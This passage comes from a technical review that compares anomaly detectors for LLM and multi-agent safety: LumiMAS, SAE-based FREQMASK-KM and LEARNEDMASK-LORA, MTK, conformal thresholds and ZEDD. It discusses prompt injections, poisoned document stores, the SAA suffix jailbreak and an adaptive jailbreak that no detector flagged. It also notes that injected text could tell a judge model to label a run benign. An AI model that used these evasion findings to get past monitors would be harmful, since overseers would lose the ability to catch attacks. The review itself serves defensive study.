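When prompted to judge the same runs, GPT-4o was much better than the autoencoders at spotting bias, catching 93% with an FPR of 11%, but it flagged 87% of harmless runs in the web-page test. The combined autoencoder took about 0.06 seconds per run on average, while the fastest method based on a language model took more than eight seconds. Training all the autoencoders for the trip planner took just over an hour on an ordinary processor.

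That matters because LumiMAS needs retraining when an application changes. Rewording one agent's description raised the trip planner's false positive rate only from 25% to 27%, but adding a weather tool raised it to 89%, as mentioned earlier.

### A second opinion on each alarm

LumiMAS passes each flagged run to a second-stage agent, a language model that reads the log. This agent can label the run as one of five kinds of failure or as benign, and a benign label cancels the alarm. Another agent then tries to identify which member of the team caused the problem. The next table shows the effect of the second stage on the combined detector. The starting figures in the table differ slightly from the averages above.

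| Failure | Detected, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 63% → 58% | 10% → 2% |
| Bias | 69% → 62% | 37% → 31% |
| Direct injection, false information | 90% → 75% | 27% → 7% |
| Direct injection, wasted resources | 100% → 83% | 27% → 4% |
| Direct injection, hidden trigger | 51% → 50% | 27% → 4% |
| Injection through web pages | 97% → 85% | 3% → 0% |
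| Poisoned document database | 64% → 60% | 64% → 22% |

On average, the false positive rate fell from 28% to 10%. The average detection rate also fell, from 76% to 68%, a loss the paper calls slight. For three of the attacks, the agent dismissed 12 to 17 of every 100 instances that the detector would have caught. Whether the reduction in false alarms is worth the missed attacks depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

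The second stage also removes much of the speed advantage. Average processing time rose from a fraction of a second to between 7 and 13 seconds, and average token use ranged from about 5,600 to 43,000, depending on the test. LumiMAS limits this overhead by calling the agent only after an alarm, so the total overhead depends on the autoencoder's false-alarm rate.

In a separate test of its labels, the second-stage agent recognised 95% of benign runs but often mistook attacks for hallucinations. Such a mistake still raises an alarm, but an operator who trusts the label may look for a faulty model instead of an intruder. The agent also reads text that an attacker may have written, which could include an instruction to label the run benign. The tests didn't measure how well the agent would resist such an instruction, because the attacks targeted the working agents.

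## How the methods compare when tested on the same data

A k-means result from one study cannot fairly be compared with an autoencoder result from another, because the data and attacks differ. Chen and colleagues ran seven detectors and a supervised classifier on activations from the same six language models, which allows a direct comparison. Two other studies compared detectors on runs by AI agents.

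### Safe and unsafe answers from six models

The models range in size from Qwen2-1.5B (about 1.5 billion parameters) to Gemma 4 26B. Many of the roughly 206,000 safe examples for each model are exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Others come from the three benchmarks that also supplied the unsafe examples: BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks on the model, generated here in eight ways). The safe examples from HarmBench are attacks that the model refused.

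The detectors were trained on 80% of the safe examples and tested on the other 20%, along with about 314,000 unsafe ones. Every detector used the activations at the last token of the model's answer, so its score could reflect both the user's request and whether the model complied. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same detectors would screen prompts before the model answers.

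The harmless test items came from the same sources as the reference data, so a detector is less likely to flag them than a new customer's messages. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources, their clustering detector's AUROC was 0.75 or lower on every model.

### Two detectors built on sparse features

Chen and colleagues designed two of the seven detectors themselves. FREQMASK-KM combines k-means with a sparse autoencoder (SAE):

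1. The SAE turns the activations of each safe example into 16,384 features.
2. K-means groups the safe examples by these features, into 50 to 200 clusters depending on the model.
3. The builder counts how many safe examples activate each feature and keeps the most common ones, between 25 and 400 of them. All clusters share this selection, called the mask.
4. For a new answer, the detector finds the nearest cluster centre using all the features. It then adds up the differences between the answer and that centre on the kept features only.

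The score is

s(x) = Σ_{j ∈ M} |z_j(x) − μ_j|,

where M is the mask, z_j(x) is the strength of feature j in the new answer and μ_j is its value at the nearest centre. Suppose the mask keeps three features, with values of 2, 0.5 and 1 at the centre and 5, 0.5 and 0 in the new answer. The score is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. A feature outside the mask adds nothing, even if it is very strong in the new answer and no safe example ever activated it.

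Discarding such features seems risky, since they could be the clearest sign of something new. Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe answers in the same cluster usually activated nearly the same features but at different strengths, so common features can carry a useful signal. But they measured this overlap only among the features in the mask, so the result doesn't show that the discarded features were useless.

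LEARNEDMASK-LORA also starts with k-means clusters of SAE features, but it scores answers by reconstruction error. For each cluster, it learns a separate mask that switches off as many features as possible while still letting the SAE rebuild that cluster's activations. A small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), then tunes the SAE to the cluster. The score is

s(x) = ‖a − D_c(m_c ⊙ E_c(a))‖,

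where a is the answer's activations, E_c and D_c are the cluster's tuned encoder and decoder, and m_c is its mask. With the activations already stored, this detector took about an hour to fit on one older graphics processor, and FREQMASK-KM took about ten minutes.

### A high AUROC can hide many misses

Among the other detectors, a one-class SVM (support vector machine) learns a boundary that encloses most of the safe data. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to place safe examples close to a single point, then scores new examples by their distance from it. CVDD does the same with several points. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained a linear probe on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

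The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, followed by the results for one of them, Llama 3 8B. "Detected" is the share of unsafe answers flagged at a 5% false-positive rate (FPR).

| Detector | AUROC, five models | Detected, five models | AUROC, Llama 3 8B | Detected, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.909 | 62% | 0.912 | 45% |
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.904 | 47% | 0.937 | 46% |
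| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% | 0.906 | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% | 0.913 | 41% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 44% | 0.841 | 19% |
| CVDD | 0.692 | 38% | 0.665 | 35% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% | 0.475 | 4% |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 94% | 0.972 | 91% |

On Llama 3, FREQMASK-KM's AUROC is only 0.035 below the probe's, but at a 5% false positive rate (FPR) it misses 54% of unsafe answers, while the probe misses about 9%. AUROC compares unsafe answers with all harmless ones, whereas detection at a 5% FPR requires an unsafe answer to score higher than 95% of harmless answers. An unsafe answer that scores higher than only 90% of them therefore contributes to a high AUROC but is still missed.

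The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On Gemma, FREQMASK-KM and the Gaussian mixture have almost the same AUROC (0.856 and 0.861), but FREQMASK-KM catches 26% of unsafe answers and the Gaussian mixture catches 62%. On Ministral 8B, the one-class SVM has a lower AUROC than the four detectors above it in the table but catches the most unsafe answers (69%). Two linear probes on Llama 3 have the same AUROC of 0.972, but the one that uses SAE features catches 91% and the one that uses raw activations catches 75%.

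Every one-class detector except Deep SVDD did worst on the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, and none reached an AUROC of 0.80 there. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the model's internal representations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised probe scored 0.982 on the same model. Safe and unsafe answers can be told apart from the activations, but the unsafe ones apparently aren't unusual enough for a detector trained only on safe answers to identify them reliably.

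Deep SVDD did worse than chance on three of the five larger models, and its results varied widely between training runs. Chen and colleagues cite the results of Deep SVDD and CVDD as evidence that standard autoencoders do badly because they compress all the data in the same way. But they did not test a plain autoencoder, and a plain autoencoder did about as well as nearest neighbours in Xiao and Fan's tests on text embeddings.

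### Is local sparsity essential?

Chen and colleagues attribute their results to "local sparsity", meaning that similar inputs activate the same small set of SAE features. A detector that compares an answer with its neighbours therefore works with far fewer than 16,384 dimensions. They argue that any successful detector must exploit this property, by design or implicitly.

The mean AUROC of CVDD, the clustering detector mentioned earlier, rose from 0.692 to 0.806 with SAE features. Removing the mask from FREQMASK-KM lowered its AUROC on the two largest models, from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma. The number of clusters was chosen again for the unmasked version, so an unsuitable number doesn't explain the drop. But on the other four models, the mask changed AUROC by at most 0.014.

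They also construct an artificial case to show how a mask could help. One feature separates safe from unsafe items perfectly, while D other features switch on at random in both. The useful feature is also the most common, so a mask that keeps only the most common feature gives an AUROC of 1. Without the mask, AUROC approaches 0.5 as D grows, because the random features outweigh the useful one. This example doesn't show that real activations behave this way.

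Their main theorem is about how much safe data FREQMASK-KM needs. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal version that knows the true distribution of safe data. Under the theorem's assumptions, the share of safe items on which the two disagree is, with high probability, at most

η + L₀ε.

Here η is the share of safe items that the two versions assign to different clusters, ε bounds the error in the cluster centres, and L₀ reflects how densely safe scores are concentrated near the threshold. With K clusters of similar size and n safe examples, the sampling part of the error shrinks roughly as √(Ks/n), where s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster. The data needed to find the mask grows only logarithmically with the total number of SAE features, which helps explain how a detector with 16,384 features could learn from a manageable amount of data. But the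 theorem does not guarantee that k-means finds good clusters or, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that the ideal detector can tell safe from unsafe.

The head-to-head results are harder to reconcile with the claim that exploiting local sparsity is "essential". Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture use raw activations, with no SAE and no mask, and their mean AUROCs of 0.893 and 0.903 nearly match the new detectors' 0.904 and 0.909. Both methods learn which directions hardly vary in safe data, which could count as exploiting local sparsity implicitly, but then almost any good result would confirm the claim.

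The CVDD comparison is also hard to interpret. The SAE replaced a network that CVDD had to train for itself, so the improvement may come partly from removing a badly trained network. The Gaussian mixture, which also describes the data with several centres, did well without sparse features.

A variant of FREQMASK-KM that chooses the most common features separately in each cluster had a mean AUROC of 0.790, against 0.904 for the shared mask. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because separate masks should do better if the important features differ from one neighbourhood to the next. LEARNEDMASK-LORA does well with a separate mask for each cluster, so local masks can work, but frequency seems to be a poor way to choose them. Sparse features are a reasonable option, especially for distance scores on larger models, but a builder can get similar average results without them.

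### Good settings were hard to find without attacks

Chen and colleagues fitted the one-class detectors to safe data but chose most of their settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. They did this for both the older and the new methods, so it doesn't obviously favour either. But someone with only safe data should expect worse results than those in the table.

FREQMASK-KM was particularly sensitive to its settings. On Ministral, it scored 0.914 with 50 clusters, 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 8B with 100 clusters, it scored 0.915 when it kept 200 features and 0.378, well below chance, when it kept 50. On GPT-oss, it scored higher with 50 features (0.875) than with 200 (0.748). Someone building a detector with only harmless data would get little warning of these failures.

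The adapters in LEARNEDMASK-LORA raised AUROC by 0.096 on Llama 3 but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss. Chen and colleagues therefore switched them off for GPT-oss and for Qwen2-1.5B, where they also worsened detection. The choice of layer also affected the results, though the researchers did not tune it. On HarmBench attacks against Llama 3, FREQMASK-KM scored 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference because the other settings stayed at the values chosen for layer 25.

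Mahalanobis distance was much easier to set up than the Gaussian mixture. Its main setting is a small constant that stabilises the covariance matrix, and the same value was best on all six models. The best number of components for the Gaussian mixture ranged from 10 to 100. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another benchmark, covering seven kinds of misaligned behaviour in LLMs, in which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall. Mahalanobis distance is a sensible first detector for builders who have no labelled attacks, although the Gaussian mixture caught more unsafe answers on average.

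Xiao and Fan found that detectors' scores across datasets and text embeddings follow only a few patterns, so a builder can measure some combinations and predict the rest. But each measurement still requires labelled anomalies.

Chen and colleagues also tested FREQMASK-KM against a jailbreak that keeps adjusting its wording until the model stops refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack adapted only to the model's refusals and did not use the anomaly score. The detector therefore failed at its intended job of catching unfamiliar attacks, although Chen and colleagues present the result as the usual weakness of a fixed defence against an attacker who can adapt.

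### Loops, errors and wrong turns in agents' runs

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, compared detectors on ordinary failures by teams of agents. One team answered questions about the stock market, and the other did research and wrote documents. The researchers varied the questions, the system prompts and the underlying language models to get a range of behaviour. They described each run with 16 features, including token use, delays, number of steps and tools called.

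A run counted as anomalous if it recorded an error, called any agent or tool more than once, or departed from the path an expert expected. The stock-market data contain 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs, which add up to 4,725, although the paper gives the total as 4,275.

The study reports accuracy, precision and recall but not the false-positive rate, which readers can work out from the other figures. The stock-market test set has 438 anomalous runs and about 271 normal ones. K-means had a recall of 95.4%, so it caught 418 anomalies. Its precision was 83.3%, so it flagged about 502 runs in total. The other 84 flags were false alarms, which means k-means wrongly flagged about 31% of the normal runs despite an accuracy of 85%.

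The same calculation gives the other false-alarm rates in the table. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, learned from runs labelled normal or anomalous. SVDD and isolation forest learned from normal runs only. SVDD, the method on which Deep SVDD builds, draws a tight boundary around those runs. K-means flagged runs in small or sparse clusters.

| Method | Stock market, detected | Stock market, false alarms | Research and writing, detected | Research and writing, false alarms |
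|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 97% | 0.4% | 99% | 12% |
| SVDD | 96% | 3% | 98% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | 97% | 23% | 92% | 16% |
| K-means | 95% | 31% | 81% | 14% |

On the stock-market runs, the methods caught similar shares of anomalies but differed greatly in false alarms. SVDD came close to XGBoost on those runs but did worst on the research and writing runs. That test set has only 49 normal runs, so each false alarm adds about two percentage points to the false-alarm rate, and the order of the methods could easily change with more data.

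Anomalies make up 62% of the stock-market test set, so a program that flagged every run would be 62% accurate. Real traffic should contain far fewer failures. If one run in 100 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the precision of k-means would drop from 83% to about 3%. A method that looks for small clusters also relies on anomalies being rare, which they aren't in this test set. Pathak and colleagues tuned all the methods on a validation set, which probably helped k-means work despite this.

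The features also overlap with the labelling rule. Under that rule, any run that calls the same tool twice is anomalous, and the features include both the total number of steps and the number of different steps. These two, along with the numbers of tools and agents, were among the most influential features for XGBoost and SVDD. The detectors may therefore have partly learned the rule rather than how to detect failure in general.

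SVDD missed 16 stock-market anomalies, and XGBoost, which was trained on labelled examples, missed 13 of the same 16. Many of the missed runs took a short wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error, so their features looked normal. The study was designed to find silent failures like these, and labelled examples did little to improve their detection.

### Wrong answers that look normal

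*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which teams of agents solve computer-generated escape rooms. An agent might have to pick the real clue from several fakes, solve the mathematics or programming problem in it, convert the answer to other units and use it to adjust a thermometer. The program that generates each room has the correct answers, so it can label every action automatically.

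Ma and colleagues tested 25 methods on 17,180 actions, about 20% of which were wrong. All the detectors in the next table except DOMINANT received token counts, delays and an embedding of the agents' outputs up to that point. DOMINANT is an autoencoder that rebuilds a graph of the messages between agents. DeepSAD is Deep SVDD trained with some labelled anomalies, here 5% of them.

The last column averages the AUROCs for each type of action, such as choosing a clue or converting units.

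| Method | Labels used in training | AUROC, all actions together | AUROC, average by action type |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours | None | 0.488 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | None | 0.543 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder | Normal actions only | 0.511 | 0.59 |
| Deep SVDD | Normal actions only | 0.592 | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM | Normal actions only | 0.600 | 0.61 |
| DOMINANT | Normal actions only | 0.702 | 0.45 |
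| DeepSAD | Normal actions, 5% of anomalies | 0.803 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | All | 0.878 | 0.78 |

When all actions were tested together, the plain autoencoder did not do significantly better than chance. The study did not include k-means or DBSCAN. Ma and colleagues conclude that existing methods depend heavily on labels. The gap between one-class methods and DeepSAD suggests that even a modest number of known failures is valuable.

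Judged by overall AUROC, DOMINANT is the best detector that doesn't use labelled anomalies, but its average falls to 0.45 when it compares only actions of the same type (last column). Error rates differ widely between types. Agents got 43% of the final thermometer-style adjustments wrong, but only 0.5% of the checks on whether a puzzle was solved. A detector can therefore get a good overall AUROC by giving higher scores to the types that fail more often, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. XGBoost and DeepSAD also lost some of their advantage when comparing actions of the same type, but stayed ahead of the one-class methods. These averages are rough because some action types have very few failures.

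Isolation forest caught 97% of the anomalies in the stock-market runs but was barely better than chance on MAADBench, probably because the failures were of different kinds. A loop adds steps and tokens, whereas an arithmetic mistake can leave an action's length, format and subject unchanged. Ma and colleagues could not run the same detectors on both datasets because Pathak and colleagues' data were still not public when MAADBench appeared.

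Ma and colleagues also asked four versions of Gemma 4 to judge the actions. The Gemma models' AUROCs ranged from 0.542 to 0.596 without examples, and from 0.571 to 0.628 with three normal and three anomalous examples in the prompt. These models needed roughly a hundred times as much computation as the conventional detectors. Their results also depended on which model had produced the actions. With examples, the largest version's AUROC varied by almost 0.38 across those source models.

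One mistake often led to others in the same puzzle. On average, the 25 methods caught 29% of the mistakes that started such a chain and 47% of those in the middle of one, so an alarm would often come too late to prevent the later mistakes. Even these rates are optimistic, because Ma and colleagues set each threshold using the true number of anomalies in the test set.

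## Setting the threshold and counting the false alarms

Nobody who runs a live detector knows how many attacks a day's traffic contains, so the threshold usually has to come from harmless examples. As described earlier, the builder scores a set C of harmless calibration messages and picks the threshold that flags a share α of them, where α is the allowed false-positive rate (FPR):

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

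where Q₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile, the value that a share α of the scores exceed. With 200 messages and α = 0.05, the builder sorts the scores and puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest. The messages must be new to the detector. An autoencoder, for example, rebuilds its own training examples unusually well, so a threshold based on them would be too low and would cause extra false alarms.

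### How much chance affects the rate

Ten messages above the threshold are a small sample, and a different 200 messages from the same customers would give a different threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that if new harmless messages come from the same distribution as the n calibration messages, and no two scores are equal, the true FPR follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 200 messages and a target α of 5%, this is Beta(10, 191). The table uses this formula to give the range that contains the true FPR nine times out of ten.

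| Calibration messages | 5% target | 1% target |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 2.7–7.7% | 0.2–2.3% |
| 1,600 | 4.1–5.9% | 0.6–1.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6–5.4% | 0.8–1.2% |

The relative spread depends on how many calibration messages lie above the threshold. It is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so a target five times stricter needs five times as much calibration data for the same relative accuracy.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, calibrated jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts with a 5% target. They calculated that chance alone could plausibly produce a measured rate of up to about 9%. This is higher than the 7.7% in the table, probably in part because measuring the rate on a limited number of new prompts adds variation. A measured rate of 8% would therefore be weak evidence of a problem with the threshold, while 20% would be strong evidence.

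### What conformal p-values guarantee

A conformal p-value compares one new message with the calibration messages. For a new message x, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If three of 200 calibration messages score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/201, or about 2%. A detector with a 5% false-alarm target flags the message, but one with a 1% target does not. For a harmless message and a target of α, P(p ≤ α) ≤ α, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α for any detector, however its scores are distributed.

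The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration messages and the new harmless message is equally likely. When all the scores are ranked, the new message is therefore equally likely to take any of the 201 places, and its probability of landing in the top ten is 10/201. If customers start writing about new subjects or in new languages, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

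Even when the guarantee applies, it doesn't ensure that the detector will catch attacks. A detector that gave every message a random score would meet the guarantee while catching only about 5% of attacks.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. A builder who draws an unlucky set may have an FPR of 7% for as long as that set is in use. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples, the adjustment raises a p-value of about 0.025 to about 0.038. The detector then flags fewer messages and may catch fewer attacks.

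The guarantee covers each message separately, so it may not hold when a builder combines several p-values. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, and an unlucky set can make many of them too small at once. Bates and colleagues show the effect on Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time.

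In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use conformal p-values to detect when a stream of jailbreaks switches to an unfamiliar type. Their detector compares each prompt with every known type and averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if even the best-matching type fits badly three times in a row. Because the conformal guarantee does not extend to a stream, they chose the alarm threshold by testing it on streams of known attacks. The detector caught 46% of the unfamiliar types. Every prompt in these streams was an attack, so the results don't show how often harmless traffic would set off an alarm.

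A similar method can guarantee a detection rate instead. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, calibrate on malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the jailbreak succeeds, and choose the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. The guarantee holds only if future attacks are exchangeable with the calibration attacks, which is unlikely if attackers invent new methods. It also does not limit false alarms, so a system that stopped every conversation at the start would satisfy it.

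### MTK: comparing a prompt with its neighbours at every layer

Tehabsim and colleagues studied how many attacks detectors catch at strict thresholds. They tested five detectors on four older open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) and twelve families of jailbreak. For the results below, they set thresholds using about 1,000 real user prompts and measured the false positive rate (FPR) on other real prompts, because thresholds set on tidier prompts did not give the intended FPR on real traffic. The attackers used published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors.

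Much of the study concerns MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics), the detector by Zhang and colleagues that uses known harmful requests as anchors. It works as follows:

1. The builder collects 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts and stores the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, MTK sorts these 1,600 examples by distance at each layer and averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest examples are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If three harmful examples are closer than any harmless one, it is 8.5. A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 such averages.
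3. An isolation forest fitted to the lists from harmless prompts scores how unusual the new list is.

Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary prompts to stay close to harmless examples throughout the model, and a jailbreak to resemble harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others. On three attacks against Llama 2, the average AUROC was 0.938 with an isolation forest as the final detector, 0.878 with a one-class SVM and 0.814 with PCA.

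The harmful examples help determine every number the isolation forest receives, so MTK is not purely one-class. Changing those examples can change which attacks MTK catches.

Of the other four detectors, GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's activations match a pattern associated with refusal. The linear probe is a classifier trained on MTK's 1,600 labelled examples. Windowed perplexity uses only the text.

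The table gives results on Llama 3. "Detected" is the average detection rate over the twelve families at thresholds set for a 5% or 1% FPR. The last two columns cover SAA, an attack that puts a harmful request into a template and adds an optimised string of text, called a suffix.

| Detector | AUROC, all families | Detected at 5% | Detected at 1% | AUROC, SAA | SAA detected at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
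| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.832 | 0.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.090 | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.586 | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 1.000 | 100% |

The probe, which is supervised, had the highest average at the 1% setting (41.6%) of any detector that uses a model's internals, on any of the four models. MTK's best average at that setting was 36.9%, on Vicuna, where its actual FPR was 2%. The table is not a fair ranking, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for Llama 3.

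### How a high AUROC can go with almost no detection

MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.918, but at the 5% setting it caught just one of 500 SAA prompts. Both figures can be true because AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the FPR, from 0% to 100%. FPRs up to 5% take up a twentieth of the curve's width, so a detector that catches nothing in that range can still have an AUROC as high as 0.95. If it catches nothing up to a 1% FPR, the maximum is 0.99.

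The result is still surprisingly poor. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would correspond to a detection rate of about 63% at a 5% FPR. SAA prompts score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts on average, but almost none reach the top few per cent, so their scores must be bunched just below the threshold.

When scores are bunched like this, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at an actual FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could lead to either result.

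MTK may miss SAA prompts because they look unusually harmless in the neighbour rankings. On three of the four models, including Llama 3, they have fewer harmful examples among their nearest neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts do. The isolation forest scores prompts by how unusual their pattern is, so this probably raises their scores somewhat, but not enough to pass the threshold. The suffix appears to be responsible, since removing it raised detection from 0.7% to 96.9% in a test with 850 different harmful requests on Llama 3.

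HiddenDetect and the linear probe miss SAA on Llama 3 because they rank these attacks badly, with AUROCs of 0.090 and 0.586 respectively. Changing their thresholds would help little, whereas a looser threshold for MTK would catch more SAA prompts but cause more false alarms.

The detectors also had gaps on attack families other than SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues looked at all 16 pairings of a model with a detector that uses its internals, counting only attack families with at least 50 prompts. In 11 pairings, at least one family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% setting. Without SAA, the count fell to nine, and eight of those involved harmful requests in Zulu.

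Perplexity caught every SAA prompt on Llama 3, even at the 1% false-alarm setting, because the suffix is hard to predict. It could therefore complement MTK, but false alarms from both detectors would count toward the same limit. A builder could keep the total at or below 1% by setting each detector to 0.5%, but MTK would then catch fewer other attacks.

### A million prompts a day

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. With MTK's average detection rates on Llama 3, a threshold with a 5% FPR would catch 74 attacks and flag about 50,000 harmless prompts, while one with a 1% FPR would catch 17 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless prompts. Precision would be about 0.15% at the 5% FPR and 0.17% at the 1% FPR. If each flag took ten seconds to review, staff would need 139 hours a day to find the 74 attacks, or 28 hours to find the 17.

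MTK's actual FPRs in this test were below the targets, at 3.2% and 0.6%. Using these rates instead raises precision only to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The number of hits also depends on attackers using all twelve families equally. If they all used SAA, MTK would probably catch none of the 100 attacks.

The general formula is

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the FPR. Here π is 0.0001, so even perfect detection at a 5% FPR would give a precision of only 0.2%. For half of the flags to be real attacks, with 74 caught, the FPR would have to be about 1 in 13,500.

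Axelsson (1999) described this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small computer network that logged a million records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR as low as 1 in 100,000 for about two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms and two intrusions a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about them. Axelsson concluded that the FPR is the limiting factor in such a system's effectiveness.

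Some recent studies report much higher precision because they assume a much larger share of attacks. *StepShield* (2026) calculates a precision of 60% for a language model that monitors agents, with a detection rate of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. It assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue, the same share as in its test set, and treats that share as realistic. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.17%.

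The same applies to Zhang and colleagues' results for MTK. They report 94% precision at a 5% FPR against GCG, an attack that adds a gibberish suffix, but half of their test prompts were attacks. With one attack in 10,000 prompts, the precision would be about 0.19%. At a 0.1% FPR, MTK caught 19% of GCG attacks. In the example, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms and 19 hits a day. Reviewing them would take under three hours, but MTK would miss the other 81 attacks.

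A builder can base the threshold on the number of flags that staff can check. If they can check 500 a day out of a million prompts, the FPR can be at most 0.05%. Setting a threshold for such a low rate takes a lot of data. With 20,000 harmless calibration prompts, only ten would lie above the threshold, so the relative uncertainty in the FPR would be about the same as for a 5% target with 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a detector could never flag anything at a 0.05% target.

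### ZEDD: setting the threshold automatically

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, automate the choice of threshold. Their method, ZEDD, looks for prompt injections in emails by comparing the embedding of each email with that of a clean version. The anomaly score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. They first trained the embedding networks on pairs labelled as clean or injected, despite the name "zero-shot".

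ZEDD fits two bell curves to the scores of a mixed batch, treating the curve with the lower average as clean emails and the other as injected ones. It then searches for a threshold that keeps the estimated false positive rate (FPR) at or below 3% and flags about half of the batch. In a test on 25,801 clean and 25,802 injected pairs, the FPR averaged 2.9% across four embedding networks, and detection rates ranged from 82% to 95%.

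The 2.9% average FPR mostly reflects the cap. When Sekar and colleagues raised the cap to 10%, the average FPR rose to about 6%, while detection hardly changed. The detection rate at a given cap is therefore more informative than the FPR. Although the average was within the original cap, the network based on Llama 3 exceeded it, with an FPR of 5.5%. The other three networks had FPRs of 1.7%, 2.2% and 2.3%. ZEDD applies the cap to its fitted curve for clean emails, so the actual rate can exceed the cap if that curve fits badly.

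Half the emails in the test batch were attacks, which suits both the pair of curves and the aim of flagging half the emails. If only 100 in a million emails were attacks, they would be too few to shape the second curve, which would probably fit a group of harmless emails instead. Aiming to flag half the batch would then push the threshold as low as the cap allowed, causing about 30,000 false alarms a day. Even if ZEDD kept the 94.5% detection rate and 2.2% FPR it achieved with the Qwen2 network, its precision would be only about 0.4%.

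Sekar and colleagues produced the clean versions by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the injected emails, and some of their examples still ask the assistant to send the message the attacker wanted. A high score may therefore partly measure how much odd formatting the rewrite removed. An incoming email also has no clean version, so a live system would have to produce one before it could calculate a score.

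## Why harmless changes in traffic set off alarms

A threshold gives the intended false-positive rate (FPR) only while harmless traffic resembles the calibration data. If the internet provider starts selling mobile phone plans, customers will ask the support chatbot about roaming and SIM cards. The reference data contain no such questions, so these messages get higher scores than questions about routers. A new jailbreak also gets a high score because it, too, is far from the reference data.

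A builder can't tell whether a new kind of message is harmful just by collecting more unlabelled traffic. The new traffic is a mixture, P = (1 − ε)P⁺ + εQ, where P⁺ is the familiar harmless traffic and Q is the new kind of message, which makes up a share ε of the total. With enough data, the builder can estimate ε and work out where Q lies in the embedding space. But Q's size and position aren't enough to tell whether it consists of questions about roaming or copies of a jailbreak, so someone has to read the messages or supply labels.

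*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows the same difficulty in tables of data, such as bank and hospital records. In four datasets, the new records differed from the old ones, but a model's prediction accuracy fell by less than about five percentage points. Five detectors that did not take accuracy into account, including nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, distinguished new records from old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. They correctly detected that the data had changed, but their results did not indicate whether the change was harmful.

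### Five ordinary changes

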